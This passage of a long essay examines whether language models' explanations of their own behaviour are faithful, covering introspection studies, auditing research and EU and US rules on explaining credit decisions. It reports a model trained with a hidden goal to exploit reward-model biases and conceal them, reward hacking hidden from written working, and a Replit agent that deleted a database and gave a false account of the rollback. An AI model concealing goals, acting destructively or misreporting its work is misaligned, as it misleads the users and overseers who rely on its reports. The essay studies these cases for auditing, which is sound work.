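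Binder and colleagues say their tasks have no practical use, because anyone who wants to know what a model would do can run it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) adds that Binder's models showed strong signs of introspection only after special training. Before that training, GPT-4o correctly predicted its own behavior in 32.6% of cases, hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. The models that ordinary users ask have probably had no such training.

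### Predicting a model without knowing its mechanism

An explanation can help a reader even if the model has no special access to itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models on questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to leave. Another model saw the question and the answer, then predicted the first model's answer to a second case that differed in at most two features. It did this with and without the first model's explanation. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the largest possible one:

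$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If an explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, it would have delivered 9 of the 30 missing points, a gain of 30%. The models' actual gains were between 11% and 37%.

A model's own explanations helped only slightly more than those of other models. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanation and 31.7% with another model's. In all five families, another model's explanation provided at least 88% of the gain from a model's own. Most of the benefit therefore came from something any capable model could supply, and only a small part may have depended on self-knowledge.

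An explanation can help a reader predict a model's answers without describing how the model computed them. Suppose a model says it judged a patient healthy because exercise causes no chest pain. A reader will then expect a different verdict for a patient who does have chest pain on exercise, and will often be right, because the model has learned the same medicine the reader knows. Claude's account of addition is an extreme example. Anyone who believes that Claude carries the 1 will correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right. The false account would lead to a wrong prediction only where carrying and estimating produce different errors, and a test on ordinary sums would include few such cases.

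Some explanations made predictions worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The principle cannot explain both choices, but a preference for sparing the women could. The researchers took only one reply to each version, so chance may have affected the choices, although Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

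These gains are compatible with the finding that explanations did not help on real conversations. General knowledge is a good guide to which of the few factors in a patient's record matter, but it helps little with the conversations, which came from a search for unexpected behaviour. Users probably ask "why?" most often when a reply has surprised them, so their situation is closer to the study of real conversations.

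### More confidence than accuracy

Language models made the predictions in these studies, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested 28 people. The participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the question a second time, but that could also have improved accuracy, which barely changed.

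The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Otherwise they could distract participants. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

The language models that Hong and Roth tested gained much more from explanations than people did, about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. The models could apparently decline to guess, so part of their improvement may have come from guessing more often. Even so, the difference is a reason not to assume that the gains reported in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* would carry over to human readers.

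Hong and Roth measured confidence in predicting GPT-4, but a user may care more about whether its answer is right. In a position paper on self-explanations, Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work by Palta, Fan and their colleagues showing that people often find these explanations persuasive even when the model's answer is wrong. Ajwani and colleagues call this effect "adversarial helpfulness". It could make errors harder to notice, because the user reads reasons for the wrong answer while deciding whether to trust it.

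### Judging explanations by their use

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose also judging self-explanations by their *actionability*, meaning whether they help people make better-informed decisions and act on them. They propose this partly because the usual tests of faithfulness work poorly on language models. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, respond differently when a comma is missing, or answer from memory after the tester removes the relevant words.

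These objections apply less to the experiments on real conversations. The researchers sampled 30 replies to account for random variation. They also had a model redo each edit from a short description, and kept only the claims for which the effect appeared again, roughly 90% of them. This makes the results less likely to depend on a trivial detail of an edit, such as a comma.

The position paper's most convincing proposal is to treat an explanation as an argument for the reader to assess. A medical assistant could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor, who can check that evidence without knowing anything about the network. Similarly, a user who just wants to check that 36 + 59 is 95 needs only Claude's description of carrying.

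However, an argument for an answer doesn't tell users what caused the answer, which they need to know if they want a different result next time. If Gemma's explanation had attributed its mistake to the script's length, the user might have cut the script down to the one function, and Gemma would still have made the mistake 93% of the time. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this point, writing that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and presenting actionability as a complement to faithfulness. Elsewhere they say that the value of explanations does not lie in revealing how the model reached its conclusion. That is reasonable when the reader wants to judge the answer, but not when they want to change the model's behaviour.

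An explanation's usefulness is also better measured by whether the action it suggests has the intended effect than by the user's impression. The participants in Hong and Roth's experiment would probably have called the explanations useful, since they felt much surer of their predictions.

Users can sometimes check a model's explanation themselves by asking which change to the prompt would alter its answer, then trying that change several times in new conversations. The change may well not have the predicted effect. In an example from *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B was asked to revise a school mathematics problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to its revised problem was 22, and when the researchers gave the problem back to the model, it answered 26.

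Lemkin could not safely rerun the deletion to test whether empty queries had caused it, but he did try the rollback, and its success showed that the agent's claim about it was false. Masad announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. All three measures would help protect users' data whatever had caused the deletion, so Replit did not have to rely on the agent's account of the cause.

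## Explanations given to auditors and regulators

Auditors usually have more time than users, and some can examine a model's activations. They also ask about things a model may have learned in training to leave out, such as the hidden goal in the model that Marks and colleagues built in 2025.

### Interviewing a model with a hidden goal

Marks and colleagues gave the model texts about an invented study of biases in reward models and trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the texts. When a user asked for the top law schools, for example, it listed five and added unrelated advice. Lindsey and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from the end of the list. In 42% of them, the model told the user to call 911 if they witnessed a crime, which its training had never directly rewarded. In 56%, it encouraged the user to vote.

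If an auditor had asked the model why it brought up 911, it would probably have said that it cared about the user's safety, since this is a natural reason to give and its training had penalised the real one.

How much an auditor can learn from a denial depends on how often models without a hidden goal also deny having one. If $G$ stands for a hidden goal and $D$ for a denial, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(G \mid D)}{P(\text{no } G \mid D)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{no } G)} \times \frac{P(D \mid G)}{P(D \mid \text{no } G)}.$$

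As an invented example, suppose that 10% of models have a hidden goal, and that 98% of these models and 99% of the others deny having one. A denial lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 9.9%. An admission raises it from 10% to only 18%, because 1% of the models without a hidden goal also admit to one. A positive result on an internal test would raise it from 10% to 67% if the test came out positive for 90% of models with a hidden goal and 5% of the others. Researchers don't yet have reliable rates like these for their tools.

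Lindsey and colleagues had internal evidence from several features. The feature for the biases was active in all 100 test dialogues, and five related features were active in 19% to 100% of them but in at most 3% of the same texts without the dialogue format. When the researchers suppressed the bias features, the share of continuations about 911 fell from 42% to 6%, and the share about voting fell from 56% to zero.

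Lindsey and colleagues already knew the hidden goal, so these results don't show that an auditor would have discovered it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* describes a similar model built from Llama. Simple methods that used only prompts and replies failed to uncover its goal. A feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the biases. However, in the version on Anthropic's site, the researchers say they are unsure whether finding this feature would have helped auditors.

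### Why this was concealment

A model can use a representation without being able to report it. Claude, for example, uses a character count to decide where to break a line but can't report that count. The suppression experiments alone therefore don't show that the model with the hidden goal was concealing anything. But Gurnee and colleagues found the words "reward" and "bias" in that model's J-space, so it could probably have mentioned them, and its training had penalised it for doing so. Lack of access is therefore unlikely to explain why it didn't mention them.

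*When Are Concealment Features Learned?* compares versions of a similar model from successive stages of training. Features associated with deflecting questions had almost no effect after the first two stages and a large one after the last. But another feature, which the post interprets as a crude tendency to hide the biases, was stronger after the first stage than in the finished model. The last stage may have refined this existing tendency.

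Concealment and lack of access can also occur in the same answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model with the hidden goal for the best ingredient to put in a soup, and it answered "Chocolate", which matched one of its trained biases. Suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". But in the attribution graph, features for ordinary cooking topics, such as herbs, contributed more to "Chocolate" than the bias features. Training had apparently also made the model recommend chocolate in any recipe out of habit. If the model had admitted that it was trying to please a reward model, it would have named a real cause but might still have been unable to report the habit, which contributed more.

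### Combining a model's statements with other evidence

Some developers' publications from 2026 compare what a model writes with other evidence about its behaviour. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon compares the model's written working with its solutions, which can reveal a reward hack that the working omits. This comparison requires no access to activations, but it works only when the hack is visible in the solution.

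Anthropic researchers used internal evidence to investigate why Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 when its code tool returned 492. Text from the natural language autoencoder led them to hypothesize that the model had already worked out the answer. The attribution graph was better evidence, but it would have been harder to interpret without a hypothesis.

An auditor can also use a model's statement as a hypothesis to test. If the model says it distrusted a tool, the auditor can reduce the number of errors in the tool's record and see whether the model accepts the tool's results more often. The auditor then relies on the test result rather than the statement.

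### A refused phone contract

The law requires companies to explain automated decisions about people, so a company that passes on its model's account is still responsible for the explanation's accuracy. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which the explanation contradicted the decision.

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, a mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, according to the Austrian court that referred the case.

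The CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the actual assessment differed from the one she had received, the company also had to explain how it had reached the actual result. The system's complexity did not relieve the company of its duty to explain. A mathematical formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the national court could accept information about how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual test measures.

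The judgment is less useful to CK for checking whether the explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended giving her the formula, the value assigned to each factor about her, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own. The CJEU did not adopt this list. A company that says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

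This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, but it can still apply when a person signs off on the result. The CJEU held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* explains.

### The right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation from deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, including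 those that assess people's creditworthiness.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable, and Article 86 has no later date. However, in summer 2026 the European Union adopted an amending regulation that postponed the rules for classifying systems such as credit scorers as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The Article 86 right depends on that classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before then. Systems already in use on that date will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

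Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation, concludes that it will not apply where the GDPR gives a right to an explanation. Article 86 could therefore matter most where an employee makes the decision and considers the model's score along with other factors. BEUC wants companies to provide explanations without waiting for a request, in enough detail for people to recognise discrimination and other breaches.

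### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The main US rule, Regulation B, is older and more specific. It implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and requires a creditor that refuses an application to give the specific, principal reasons. Under the regulation, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, citing internal standards or a failure to reach the required score is not enough.

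In its official interpretation of the regulation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe" the factors the creditor actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may list "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.

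Some of the guidance on applying this rule to AI is no longer in force. The CFPB withdrew a large set of guidance documents on 12 May 2025 in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists among them a 2022 circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the circular's message was that a creditor cannot excuse non-compliance by saying that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB also withdrew a later circular on the proper use of the regulation's sample forms, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025).

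The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the withdrawal did not change the statutes, regulations or official interpretations. Creditors no longer have an explicit warning about opaque models, but they must still give accurate reasons. They can hardly do so if they cannot find out which factors their models relied on.

### Hypothetical example: "income too low"

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications. The model refuses one applicant and writes "income too low". The bank then runs the application 100 times unchanged and 100 times with each of several changes, using values typical of accepted applicants. The numbers are invented.

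| Change to the application | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Monthly income: €2,400 to €3,000 | 90 |
| Monthly loan repayments: €300 to €150 | 81 |
| Time at current address: 7 months to 5 years | 22 |

Changing the time at the address lowers the refusal rate by 74 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5. Changing the income lowers it by 6 points, with a standard error of

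$$\sqrt{\frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{100} + \frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{100}} \approx 0.036,$$

or about 4 points, so the true effect could be zero. Suppose also that the model still writes "income too low" in 71 of the 90 refusals with the higher income. The stated reason then depends little on the applicant's income, and is probably a stock explanation for refusing a loan.

The next table compares the model's reason with an explanation that names the time at the address and gives the test result.

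| Standard | "Income too low" | Time at address, with the test result |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Fails, because it omits the principal reason | Passes; the name of the factor would be enough |
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | Fails, because it misdescribes what the system actually did | Probably passes if the bank also says which personal data it used |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Fails, because it omits the main element and the model's role | Passes if the bank also explains the model's role |

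These verdicts depend on the size of the changes. If the bank raised the income to €6,000 and refusals fell to 9, it could truthfully say that a much higher income would have led to approval. But that would not make income the principal reason, since accepted applicants typically earn far less. The bank should therefore choose its comparison values before it sees the results, because otherwise it could nearly always find a change that supports the reason its model wrote.

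### Factors, mechanisms and justifications

Regulation B requires an accurate list of the factors that determined a decision, but not a description of how they produced it. Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision and of the system's role in the procedure. Neither standard appears to require an account of the network's internal computation.

The CJEU uses more ambitious wording, referring to a right to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism involved". But "mechanism" cannot have the meaning here that it has in interpretability research. A graph of thousands of features would be no more adequate than a formula, because CK could not be expected to understand either. The Court also suggested that a counterfactual explanation may be enough, so an explanation can satisfy the GDPR without describing any activations.

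A justification is not enough under any of these rules. The bank might have a sound argument that people on €2,400 a month should not take out this loan, but that argument would not explain the refusal if the model refused the application because of how long the applicant had lived at their address. An applicant who took the argument as the reason might look for a better-paid job, apply again, and be refused for the same reason.

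A refusal notice can name the right factor without revealing what the model inferred from it. For example, the model may infer from a short time at an address that an applicant is young or has recently immigrated, but the bank could satisfy Regulation B by writing "length of residence" without checking for that inference. An auditor investigating possible discrimination could compare outcomes across groups of applicants, or change the activations that represent age or origin while leaving the application unchanged. Knowing the mechanism is more useful for such an investigation than for an ordinary refusal notice.

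One objection to strict standards for models is that nobody verifies human lenders' reasons any better. BankersOnline's *Action Audit*, an article for bank staff, says that lenders sometimes "know" that a borrower is not creditworthy and have to work out afterwards how they know. A clerk who fills in the notice may have to guess what the loan officer was thinking. Psychological research on reconstructed reasons suggests that the officer's own explanation could also be wrong.

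The objection is right about current practice, but it is a poor argument for accepting a model's unchecked account. Regulation B requires accurate reasons whether a person or a model makes the decision. A bank can also easily have a model judge the same application a hundred times with no memory of its earlier judgments, which it can't do with a loan officer. And a model that has learned a false stock reason may repeat it to thousands of applicants. The comparison is a better argument for checking people too. Researchers could give loan officers files that differ in one detail, much as Nisbett and Bellows did with job applications.

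### Evidence that should accompany an account

Showing that a model's account draws on the computation behind its answer requires much stronger evidence. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, September 2026) proposed a standard for such claims. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. This raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their choice, three of the four models tested cited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

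The omission doesn't show whether the computation that produces the explanation uses the expert's opinion without mentioning it, or does not use it at all. To find out, a researcher can change the activations and see how the explanation changes. But almost any change to the activations may have some effect. Eftekharizadeh therefore subtracts the effect of a control:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0).$$

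Here $I_C$ is an intervention on the supposed representation of the option the expert named, $I_0$ is a matched intervention that carries no information about that option, and $\Delta$ is the effect on the explanation.

The result can depend on the choice of control. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations that predicted the named option very well. Changing the activations along this direction had a larger effect than changing them along a random direction with similar geometry. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels for the named option and fitted another direction by the same procedure, this direction produced 61% to 76% of the original effect. Most of the effect was therefore not specific to what the expert had said. In a fourth model, one result passed the test, but the two interventions had changed the activations by different amounts.

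By this standard, a failed test means only that the model's use of the information is "not established", because the model may use it in a way the test did not cover. Eftekharizadeh also fixed the methods and decision rules before looking at the final test data. Auditors would need to do the same, since someone who tries enough layers and intervention strengths will eventually find a combination that seems to work.

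Ferrara makes a related proposal for oversight that relies on models' reports about themselves. Researchers who compare an altered model's reports with those from unaltered runs should also compare them with its reports after equally disruptive random changes, and with the guesses of a copy that sees only the visible output. Equal disruption is hard to achieve, and Ferrara managed it in only one of eight models. Ferrara also tried the method on a model trained to report correctly. Auditors could similarly try their tools first on a model with a planted goal, as long as the people using the tools do not know the goal.

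Such controls are also useful in simpler cases. An auditor who reports that suppressing bias features reduced advice about 911 from 42% to 6% should also report the effect of suppressing unrelated features by the same amount. In the loan example, the bank could change something irrelevant, such as the application's reference number. If refusals then fell by 5 points, only 1 point of the 6-point effect of changing income could be attributed to income.

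For an ordinary refusal, the bank could keep a short record of the model's version, the full prompt, the stated reason, the changes the bank tested, and the number of refusals after each change. The applicant would need only the result in plain language. A regulator would need the full record and enough access to the model to repeat some of the tests, because the bank could otherwise report only the tests that suited it.

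EU law already provides for some access of this kind. Under the amended AI Act, the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, can order companies to provide access to the systems it supervises and to explain them. It can also appoint independent experts, and it can fine companies that supply incorrect or misleading information. It supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same group, as well as systems on very large online platforms. A bank that builds its loan assessor on another company's model would normally answer to a national authority instead.
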